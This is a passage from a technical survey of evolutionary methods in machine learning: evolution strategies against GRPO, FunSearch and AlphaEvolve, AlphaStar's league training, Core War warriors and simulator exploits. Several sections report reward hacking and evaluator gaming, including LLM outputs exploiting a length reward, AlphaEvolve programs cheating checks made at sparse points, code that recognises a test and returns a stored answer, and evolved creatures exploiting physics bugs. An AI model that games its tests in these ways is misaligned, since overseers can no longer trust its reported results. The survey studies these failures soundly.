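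Later comparisons were less favourable. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, 2026) used the same evolution strategy code but a different implementation of GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, 2026) ran their own comparison. The table gives the percentage of Countdown problems solved after training.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
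|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Same | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Same | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 51.6 | 39.4 |
| Same | Hoy and colleagues | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6 | 74.5 |

On the smallest Llama model, the two studies got similar results from the evolution strategy but very different ones from GRPO. Much of the evolution strategy's original advantage on that model probably came from a weak GRPO baseline, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good GRPO settings. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks, usually by three or four points, although the gap on that Llama model was 22. Hoy and colleagues found the evolution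 strategy ahead on all four of their tasks when they gave it 300 rounds, and on three when they gave it 100.

Larger populations became practical when Sarkar and colleagues found a way to generate noise with less computation. Their method, EGGROLL, can build the noise for a table of weights by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This restricts each copy to a very limited pattern of variation, but the sum over many copies is not restricted in this way. For models with a billion weights and large populations, training became about a hundred times faster.

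EGGROLL brought a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35 per cent on Countdown, against 23 per cent for GRPO with the same hardware and training time. The model was an RWKV, a type that needs little memory for each answer it is writing, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight RWKV model from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO needed too much memory to be tested on that model.

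Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with a population of 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained by gradient descent with the same amount of data per step, but training it took about 180 times as much processor time.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that EGGROLL still follows a transformed version of the blurred score's gradient despite its restricted noise. They also halved the number of tests by scoring each noise pattern once, whereas EGGROLL scores it twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted from them. Given equal time, their version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 experiments on models of up to 14 billion weights, and it was never significantly worse.

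### Does it exploit rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Their evidence comes from training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a few meaningless symbols could score as well as a correct word. GRPO sometimes produced such symbols when it had little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, but a stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy produced no such answers even without a penalty, and it earned about as much reward.

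The researchers suggest two reasons. First, GRPO explores by choosing words at random, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that exploits the reward, whereas their evolution strategy varies the weights and has each copy always choose its most likely next word. Second, they argue that an exploit usually works only for a narrow range of weights, so most copies with similar weights would score badly.

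The second argument depends on the shape of the exploit. If the intended solution is the narrow peak in the earlier example and the exploit is the plateau, averaging over noisy copies favours the exploit. An evolution strategy has exploited a bug in the Atari game Q*bert. The experiment with short answers covers only one model and one reward, with four runs per setting, which is too little to show that exploits are generally narrow.

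### Forgetting and random drift

In the same experiment, the evolution strategy changed the model's output probabilities less than GRPO did for a similar reward. Qiu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had kept its other abilities. Abdi and colleagues tested this more directly by training a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown and measuring its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for everyday descriptions. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. With the evolution strategy, it kept falling after Countdown accuracy stopped improving at about 200 rounds, and ended roughly 10 per cent below its best value.

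Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. The model trained with the evolution strategy also forgot some of what it had just learned. Over three runs, its average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5 per cent after the first task to 64.9 after the fourth, though the runs differed widely. Countdown accuracy hardly changed with GRPO.

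The likely cause is a form of hitchhiking. A noisy copy may score well because of changes to a few weights, but the update adds a share of all its noise, including changes to weights that had no effect on the score. With only 30 copies, these irrelevant changes don't cancel out. They accumulate as a random walk, and Hoy and colleagues calculate that the distance from the starting weights should be about

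α × √(Td/N)

after T rounds with N copies and d weights. Their settings were α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d of about 4 billion. For 100 rounds the formula gives 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. For 400 rounds it gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights only 1.84 by then. Almost all the movement under the evolution strategy was therefore drift, with a tiny useful component that was still enough to learn the tasks.

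Most of the drift does no harm to the trained task. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights from the two methods in various proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as the originals. But the program scored copies only on that task, so nothing counteracted changes that damaged other abilities. A model that performs well on Countdown despite the noise might still lose general knowledge because of it.

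Both studies of forgetting used populations of 30 copies. By the formula, using 3,000 copies with the other settings unchanged would reduce the drift to a tenth, but each round would need a hundred times as many tests.

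## How is program code evolved, and what do language models change?

The two previous methods work on neural networks, whose weights are numbers that an algorithm can adjust slightly or average. Programs can't be averaged, and changing one random character often stops a program from running. Evolving code therefore requires a way to make altered copies that still run.

Genetic programming stores each program as a tree. The tree for x + 3 has the plus sign at the top and x and 3 on branches below it. In a longer program, the branches divide further. If every operation accepts any value that the others can produce, any branch can replace any other and the result will still run. Nichael Cramer published a version of the idea in 1985, and John Koza developed it in a series of books from 1992. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* presents genetic programming as an extension of the genetic algorithm,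 an older method that evolves strings of fixed length.

### One generation of small programs

Suppose we want a program that computes x² + x, and the computer has only the correct answers for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 2, 6 and 12. It adds up how far each program's four answers are from the correct ones, and a lower total error is better. Four random programs might score as follows.

| Program | Answers | Error |
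|---|---|---|
| A: x + x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| B: x × x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
| C: x + 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12 |
| D: 2 − x | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 22 |

The computer now picks parents by a lottery that favours programs with low errors. Say it picks B twice, A and C once each, and D not at all. It copies B unchanged. It crosses A with B by cutting a branch from each and swapping them. If the cut branches are A's second x and the whole of B, the offspring are x + (x × x) and x. It mutates C by replacing the 3 with a random new branch, here x + x.

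| Offspring | Made by | Error |
|---|---|---|
| x × x | Copying B | 6 |
| x + (x × x) | Crossing A and B | 0 |
| x | Crossing A and B | 14 |
| x + (x + x) | Mutating C | 4 |

One of the crossed programs is the formula wanted, though the computer never did any algebra. Real problems take far more programs and generations.

The average error has fallen from 12 to 6. Under the Price equation, four of those six points come from selection and two from the lucky mutation, if each parent of a crossed program counts as half a parent. Crossing did not change the average, because it turned errors of 8 and 6 into errors of 0 and 14. It was useful because it spread the errors out, since an engineer needs only the best program.

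Crossing programs can only rearrange pieces already in the population, and a random new branch rarely improves a program. Designers can write better operators by hand, but these tend to suit only one kind of problem.

### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model to produce the variants. One problem they gave their system, FunSearch, was to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, such that no three points lie on a line. The researchers wrote the outer program, which starts with an empty set and keeps adding the allowed point with the highest priority. Only the short function that assigns priorities evolved, starting from a version that gave every point the same priority.

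To make a new candidate, FunSearch picks two existing functions, labels them version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and adds the heading of an empty version 2. The language model writes the body of version 2. FunSearch runs the new function and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set.

Functions with higher scores go into more prompts. FunSearch groups functions that score the same on every test input, and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score. T falls as programs accumulate and then jumps back up. When T is 1, a lead in score gives the same advantage as under the exponential copying rule described for population-based training, and halving T squares that advantage. Within a group, shorter functions are more likely to be picked, which works against the tendency of evolved code to grow.

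In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found it. It also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated lists of 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent for a standard rule. The results took around a million samples from the model.

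### How AlphaEvolve makes a new program

DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. It needs fewer samples and can change much more code.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
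| Time to test a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Can be hours, on many machines |
| What the model reads | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background material |
| Number of scores | One | One or several |

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. In the paper's example, the program trains an image classifier. AlphaEvolve's database supplies a parent program whose classifier got 86.2 per cent of images right, and other programs as inspiration, including one whose classifier got 79.6 per cent. AlphaEvolve puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks a language model to improve the parent.

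The model's answer begins with a short explanation that the network is too small. It then lists edits, each giving some existing lines and their replacements. One edit increases the network's blocks from three to six, and another switches to a training algorithm that discourages large weights. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to a copy of the parent, runs the scoring function, and stores the new program with its scores. Many of these cycles run at once.

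In the 2025 version, a fast Gemini model supplied many candidates and a stronger one occasionally supplied better ones. Users can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that weak programs never reach the ones that need the most computation. They can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. The prompt instructions can evolve too, in a separate database, making them a second unit of selection.

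### Islands and a grid

If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, the descendants of one program could soon fill it, much as the descendants of one network took over in population-based training. AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older ideas to prevent this.

The first is to divide the population into islands that evolve separately. Every four hours, FunSearch erases the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a random surviving island. Selection therefore acts on islands as well as on programs, so a decent program can disappear because its island did badly, while worse programs survive on a better island.

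The other idea, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features other than their score and keeps the highest-scoring program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. With three bands for each, the grid has nine cells. A short, simple program that scores 60 competes only with other short, simple programs, so a long, complicated program that scores 90 can't displace it. The short program can then appear in later prompts and contribute an idea that the leading family lacks.

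### What it has found

AlphaEvolve's best-supported results are mathematical, because anyone can check the answers without trusting the program that found them. The best known is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work when each entry is itself a matrix, which is how such a method extends to large matrices. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, using the new method at every level saves about 12 per cent of the multiplications. It won't necessarily save time, because multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four ordinary multiplications.

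AlphaEvolve evolved a search program through 15 mutations, and that program found this method. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used the same approach on most of their 67 problems. Each evolved program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, so one slow call to a language model can start a search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers in most cases, improved on several and fell short on others. In the earlier work by Novikov and colleagues, it had matched the record on about 75 per cent of more than 50 problems and beaten it on about 20 per cent. Many of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal balls around a central one, where the record had been 592.

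The industrial results are harder for outsiders to check. According to Novikov and colleagues, an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which they measured after deployment. Another rule sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent and cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, though Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design software found the same improvement.

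Researchers outside Google have obtained new results with open-source versions of AlphaEvolve. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used one of these, OpenEvolve, to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine of their crossings. For three grid sizes, such as 11 by 21 with 116 ones, their answer reached the known upper limit and so settled the maximum. Each size cost less than $30. But the system found only four of the seven known answers they tested it on. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

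By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. On 9 July 2026, Google made it available to all its cloud customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, which they run on their own machines. Google's service proposes new programs and receives the scores. In one of the many customer results in the announcement, the payments company Klarna reports testing nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubling the throughput of a training system. These results are customers' own accounts in the seller's announcement, so they are weaker evidence than a mathematical result that anyone can verify.

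### Inheritance through text

Both versions of genetic programming meet Lewontin's conditions, and they differ mainly in where variation comes from and what offspring inherit.

| | Classical genetic programming | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | A program tree | The text of a program |
| Source of variation | Random branches and swaps | Edits by a language model |
| What offspring inherit | Exact copies of their parents' branches | The parent's unedited lines, and sometimes ideas from other programs in the prompt |
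| What decides which programs are copied | Score, with some luck | Score, with some luck, and competition within islands or cells |

AlphaEvolve's edits leave most of a long program unchanged, so heredity is strong. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a database that records each program's parents, which lets users trace lineages. In FunSearch, the model reads two functions and then writes a whole new one. The offspring resembles its parents only as far as the model reproduces what it has read, but that is still enough for selection to work.

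Each of Georgiev and colleagues' search programs inherits code and also starts from the best answer that earlier programs found. As a result, selection at first favours programs that make large, rough improvements and later favours those that make fine adjustments. An early winner might score badly if it appeared again near the end.

The larger departure from biology is that the variation is not random. Godfrey-Smith's recipe requires inheritance without a bias in one direction, but AlphaEvolve prompts the model to make changes that raise the score. In the Price equation, any improvement from the edits themselves belongs to the transmission term. Random changes to working code do more harm than good on average, so selection has to make up the loss. Informed edits reduce the loss and may turn it into a gain, which makes the process a little more like gradient descent. Selection still helps,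 at least in the two tests by Novikov and colleagues, where results were worse when the model always started from the original program.

The information in a model's prompt can greatly affect the programs it evolves. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of evolving programs to land a simulated spacecraft, using about 45 calls to the same model for each. Two methods with little feedback in their prompts earned average rewards of 9.1 and 6.2. The third, whose prompts described how earlier programs had failed and gave hints about the task, averaged 66.6. There were only five runs per method and the results varied widely, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

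Georgiev and colleagues saw a clearer effect when they looked for small Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q of the plane's q² points. The researchers then ran the experiment again and told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, but not how to do it. AlphaEvolve quickly found sets that left out nearly that many, and eventually matched the figure. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about a million.

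This gives designers a form of control that animal breeders lack, since breeders can choose among offspring but can't ask for particular mutations. When some of Bhan and colleagues' programs came to rely too heavily on random search, the researchers discouraged mutations that relied on it.

### Wider reach, with a bias towards the familiar

A language model can make a large change whose parts work only together. On the way to the 48-multiplication method, AlphaEvolve changed the training algorithm, the starting values and the measure of error, adding dozens of lines of working code. Classical genetic programming would usually have to build such a change piece by piece, with intermediate programs that scored well enough to survive.

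But the model's suggestions come from what people have already written. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve good at finding answers that were "already within reach of current mathematics" but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Guo and colleagues warn that performance could fall on tasks unlike those in the model's training data. Random mutation isn't biased toward familiar code, but it produces many more useless programs.

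Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results from a mix of expensive and cheaper language models than from expensive ones alone. They suggest that the weaker models' ideas, though generally worse, add useful variety. On one easy problem, the cheapest approach was to use only a weak model, which beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the weak model never found the most elaborate constructions.

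Training also makes rediscoveries hard to interpret. In Google's announcement, Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature". Even if the prompt left the formula out, Gemini could have learned it in training. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that beating the best known answer shows that a system did not simply retrieve its answer.

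### Which errors selection can find

Evolved programs cheated on their tests long before language models, but a model lets the search exploit more flaws in an evaluator. For example, code that recognizes a test and returns a stored answer may need several lines that are useless on their own. Random mutation is unlikely to produce them together, but a model can write them in a single edit.

Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems require a condition to hold everywhere, but the evaluator can check it only at selected points. For example, if a curve must never be negative and the evaluator checks a thousand points, an evolved curve can dip below zero between them. Some programs also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the test. The researchers usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and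 Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the unstated constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

InfoQ (2026) describes fast code that is wrong in ways the tests miss. Correct and incorrect shortcuts can look very similar. Gorantala and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that lets computers calculate with data without decrypting it. In 24 hours, AlphaEvolve made a central operation 2.5 times as fast. The largest single gain came from deleting a conversion to 8-bit integers. The deletion was safe because the values ranged only from 0 to 255, and the existing number format represents whole numbers exactly up to 256. With larger values, the same edit could have produced wrong answers.

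One defence is to let evolution change only code that cannot make the answer wrong. Google's job-assignment rule ranks machines that other software has already found suitable, so a bad rule wastes capacity but doesn't send a job to a machine that can't run it. Changes to the encryption code could make its results wrong, so Gorantala and colleagues ran each candidate on random inputs, checked the security settings, and had a programmer review the winner before adding it to the library. They wanted to replace that review with an automatic check that the old and new programs always give the same results, but they describe this as an unsolved research problem.

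## How does league training select opponents and strategies?

AlphaEvolve's tests stay the same while its programs improve. Competitive games have no fixed test, because a player's results depend on its opponents, which may be learning too. League training is a method for choosing those opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues introduced it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes. Each player controls one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and neither can see everything the other is doing.

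### Going round in circles

The simplest approach is self-play, in which an agent trains against its own latest version. It has worked well for chess and Go, but it can fail in games where every strategy loses to some other strategy. Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. It learns that paper beats rock and switches to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The agent seems to improve at every step because each version beats the one before, but it is only cycling through the same three strategies.

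An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions equally often. An agent that has to face rock, paper and scissors can't do well by always playing one of them. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, at which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each option a third of the time. But the agent wastes many games on old versions that it already beats almost every time.

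### More games against harder opponents

AlphaStar's league keeps frozen copies of its agents, called past players, which no longer learn. The program matches agent A with past player B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

Here x_B is A's win rate against B, and the sum covers every past player that A could meet. The default weight is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which is large for opponents that usually beat A and zero for those that never do. The paper's formula allows any positive p. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, rebuilt the system on a small scale from the paper and its pseudocode, and their main agents use p = 2. The main agents in DI-engine's open-source version, *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, also use p = 2.

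If an agent's win rates against three past players are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, squaring one minus each win rate gives weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The table compares the resulting shares of games with those from two other rules.

| Agent's win rate | Equal shares | Hard opponents, (1 − x)² | Even matches, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

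An agent learns little from an opponent that always crushes it, so AlphaStar uses the even-match rule for agents that are struggling.

Favouring hard opponents matters most when a dangerous strategy is rare. An agent might win 95 per cent of its games against each of 99 past players but only 10 per cent against one other. If it played all 100 equally often, it would meet that opponent in 1 per cent of its games and could keep a high average without learning to beat it. Squared weights would raise that share to about 77 per cent.

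Vinyals and colleagues compared training schemes in a simplified setting with one map, one race and shorter runs. They measured playing strength with Elo ratings, as in chess. To measure forgetting, they took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
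| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Only its current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced a strong agent that forgot a lot. Adding past opponents removed most of the forgetting and slightly raised the rating.

### Main agents and exploiters

The full league had twelve learning agents, which trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 past players. All twelve started from networks that imitated human play, then learned from wins and losses by reinforcement learning. Three main agents, one for each race, were the players DeepMind wanted to end up with. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in an opponent's play, not faults in the game or its scoring.

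| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and past players | Main agents, or earlier versions of them if the current ones are too strong | All past players, favouring hard ones |
| When they add a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
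| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a quarter of copies, at random |

A main agent played 35 per cent of its games in self-play against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players, chosen by the rule for hard opponents. The remaining 15 per cent were against either older main agents it could no longer beat or past main exploiters. If there were no such opponents, those games also went to self-play.

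Main exploiters look for flaws in the main agents' current play, and league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither has to be good at StarCraft in general. An exploiter that relies entirely on one surprise attack is still useful, even if any prepared opponent would stop it, because the main agents then have to learn to prepare for it. Resetting exploiters to the imitation network makes them more likely to find different weaknesses.

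### How much of this is selection?

*TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft II league, presents AlphaStar's league as similar to population-based training. Both maintain a population of networks, but they copy networks for different reasons. When population-based training was used on the capture-the-flag agents, a copy of the winner's network replaced the loser's. AlphaStar's league keeps every past player, and no main agent takes over another's network.

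Agents in the league vary, and each copy of an agent inherits most of its weights from the previous copy, but success is only weakly linked to reproduction. A main agent adds a copy every 2 billion steps whether it is winning or losing. If the three main agents train at the same speed, they leave equal numbers of copies, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero. Gradient descent produces nearly all of their improvement, and that improvement belongs to the transmission term.

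Winning slightly affects how exploiters reproduce, because an exploiter that wins adds a copy of itself to the league sooner. But a main exploiter then resets to the imitation network, so no agent continues training from its winning weights. DI-engine calls this reset "mutate", although it discards what the agent has learned rather than altering it.

Selection is clearest in the matchmaking. A past player that keeps beating a main agent gets more games against it and so has more influence on what the agent learns. The agent learns to beat the past player's strategy rather than inheriting it, so this isn't reproduction. The past player's influence also fades as the agent learns to win. If the agent's win rate against it rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the past player's weight in the matchmaking falls from 0.64 to 0.01. If the agent later forgets how to win, the weight rises again. The past player is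 more like a parasite that its host must adapt to than like a parent. League training is therefore only partly evolutionary, because the program selects the strategies an agent must learn to beat, but the agent learns to beat them through gradient descent.

### What the exploiters contributed

In the simplified setting, adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league much harder to beat. The last column measures how well a league does when it and its rival each use their least exploitable mixture of players.

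| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters' strategies were often narrow. Exploiters quickly tried different combinations of units, while the main agents changed more gradually. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of the difference arises because most of the league's players came from exploiters. But newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, which suggests that they were improving and not just cycling through the same strategies.

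Main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which would make sense if the main agents had fewer weaknesses left. The main agents also improved against 17 test strategies from outside the league, such as an early attack with flying units, so their progress wasn't limited to opponents they had already met. The researchers had chosen these strategies by hand and trained the test players without exploiters.

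Human games contributed more than the exploiters did. In the simplified setting, an agent that learned without human games reached a rating of 149, while one that only imitated humans reached 936. Adding reinforcement learning to the imitating agent raised its rating to 1,020. The rating rose to 1,400 when the researchers also penalized the agent for straying too far from human play, and to 1,540 when they rewarded it for following strategies sampled from human games. Much of the useful variety in the league therefore came from people, so selection and gradient descent did not have to discover it from scratch.

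### Weaknesses that remained

The finished agents played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. They won 25 of their last 30 games as Protoss, but only 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg.

Opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how well the agents would perform against people who played them repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. The researchers stopped an earlier round of testing when the agents lost their anonymity after 50 games. Repeated practice can matter, as when professional testers learned to beat the capture-the-flag agents on a fixed map.

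An earlier version of AlphaStar, which could see more of the map at once and act faster than the final agents, won all ten games in two matches against professionals in December 2018. One of those professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then beat a prototype with a limited camera view. The prototype played only one race on one map, so its loss doesn't show how the final agents would have done against him.

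The human data may also have limited what the league could find. Liu and colleagues argue that relying on it so heavily makes an agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. In the ablations, however, the agents that stayed close to human play were much stronger, which suggests a difficult trade-off.

### Later leagues and language models

League training takes a lot of computation. Each of AlphaStar's twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialized AI chips, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that using three types of agent greatly increases the computation needed. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) builds on AlphaStar's league and aims to train competitive agents with less data. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applies a league to simulated football, where exploiters add copies of themselves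 so that the main agent can learn to correct its weaknesses.

Self-play for language models often doesn't involve a population. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both sets challenges and answers them, and gradient descent updates the same weights for both roles. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared different opponents for language-model agents and found self-play the most effective. It raised the average win rate against four test opponents by about 30 per cent compared with the baselines. Hard opponents may play too differently from the agent for it to learn from them, which is also why AlphaStar sometimes used more even matches.

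Other researchers have used language models to write the players. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a language model writes draughts-playing agents for a growing population. Each new agent responds to a mixture of existing ones. The paper's own system evolves computer programs that fight one another.

### Digital Red Queen

The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a game from 1984. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and a simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including one that holds an opponent's code. Some instructions end the process that runs them, so one strategy is to scatter these through memory where an opponent may run them. Other warriors make many copies of themselves or search for the opponent before attacking.

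The system starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it, then a third to defeat both, and so on. Within each round, GPT-4.1 mini rewrites existing warriors. The system sorts them into a grid like AlphaEvolve's, by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each cell. At the end of the round, the best warrior joins the opponents and never changes again.

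To score well, a warrior must survive and eliminate its rivals. In a battle between N warriors, the simulator awards N points at a constant rate, split equally among those still alive. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5.

Selection plays a larger part here than in AlphaStar's league, because only warriors that win a place in the grid can have offspring. In the main experiment, earlier champions also entered the grid at the start of each round, so they could be ancestors as well as opponents, while AlphaStar's main exploiters could only be opponents.

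Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. For 96.3 per cent of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. But the average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9 per cent of them, because it had specialized in beating the opponent it evolved against.

They then ran the system for several rounds from 96 different starting warriors. On average, later champions defeated or tied with more of a set of 317 human-written warriors that they hadn't evolved against. One hand-picked champion defeated 80 per cent of the set. Runs that used the last ten champions as opponents had 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than runs that used only the latest champion. However, warriors became more general even when they faced only the latest champion, which changed each round.

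The separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, measured by how well their warriors did against each human-written opponent, while their code stayed as varied as before. Selection acts on what a warrior does in battle, so different programs can succeed in the same way. The convergence in behaviour was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in place. Biologists use it for the idea that a species must keep adapting because its competitors do. In this system the pressure to adapt weakens over time, because each new champion joins a growing set of earlier ones and changes the test less than the last one did. AlphaStar's matchmaking avoids this by giving a new opponent many games if it is hard to beat, however large the league is.

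Some programs written by the language model exploited the simulator itself. For example, they could make numbers grow exponentially until they were extremely large, so Kumar and colleagues had to add code to handle such cases.

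## How have evolved solutions exploited faults in simulators and hardware?

Researchers have known since the 1990s that evolved solutions can score highly by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator or its specification, as the Core War programs did. In some exploits, the evaluator measures the goal correctly, but the goal is badly chosen. In others, the evaluator gets the physics or arithmetic wrong, or tests candidates under too narrow a range of conditions. Lehman and colleagues collected many examples from the people who ran the experiments.

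### Free energy in simulated physics

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that turned their joints. One goal was swimming. His simulator calculated movement in short time steps using the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step.

This shortcut can create energy from nothing. Take an object bouncing on a frictionless spring, which in reality would neither gain nor lose energy. Under the Euler method, every step multiplies its energy by

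1 + (ωΔt)²

Here ω measures how fast the object oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the object gains about 1 per cent in energy over 100 steps, too little to notice. An object that oscillates ten times as fast gains about 170 per cent over the same 100 steps.

Sims's simulator worked well for ordinary movement, but creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts built up errors in the simulation and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he selected for jumping instead, a fault in the collision code let creatures launch themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Both exploits would have been easy to spot on a screen, since no animal moves like that. Once the faults were fixed, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

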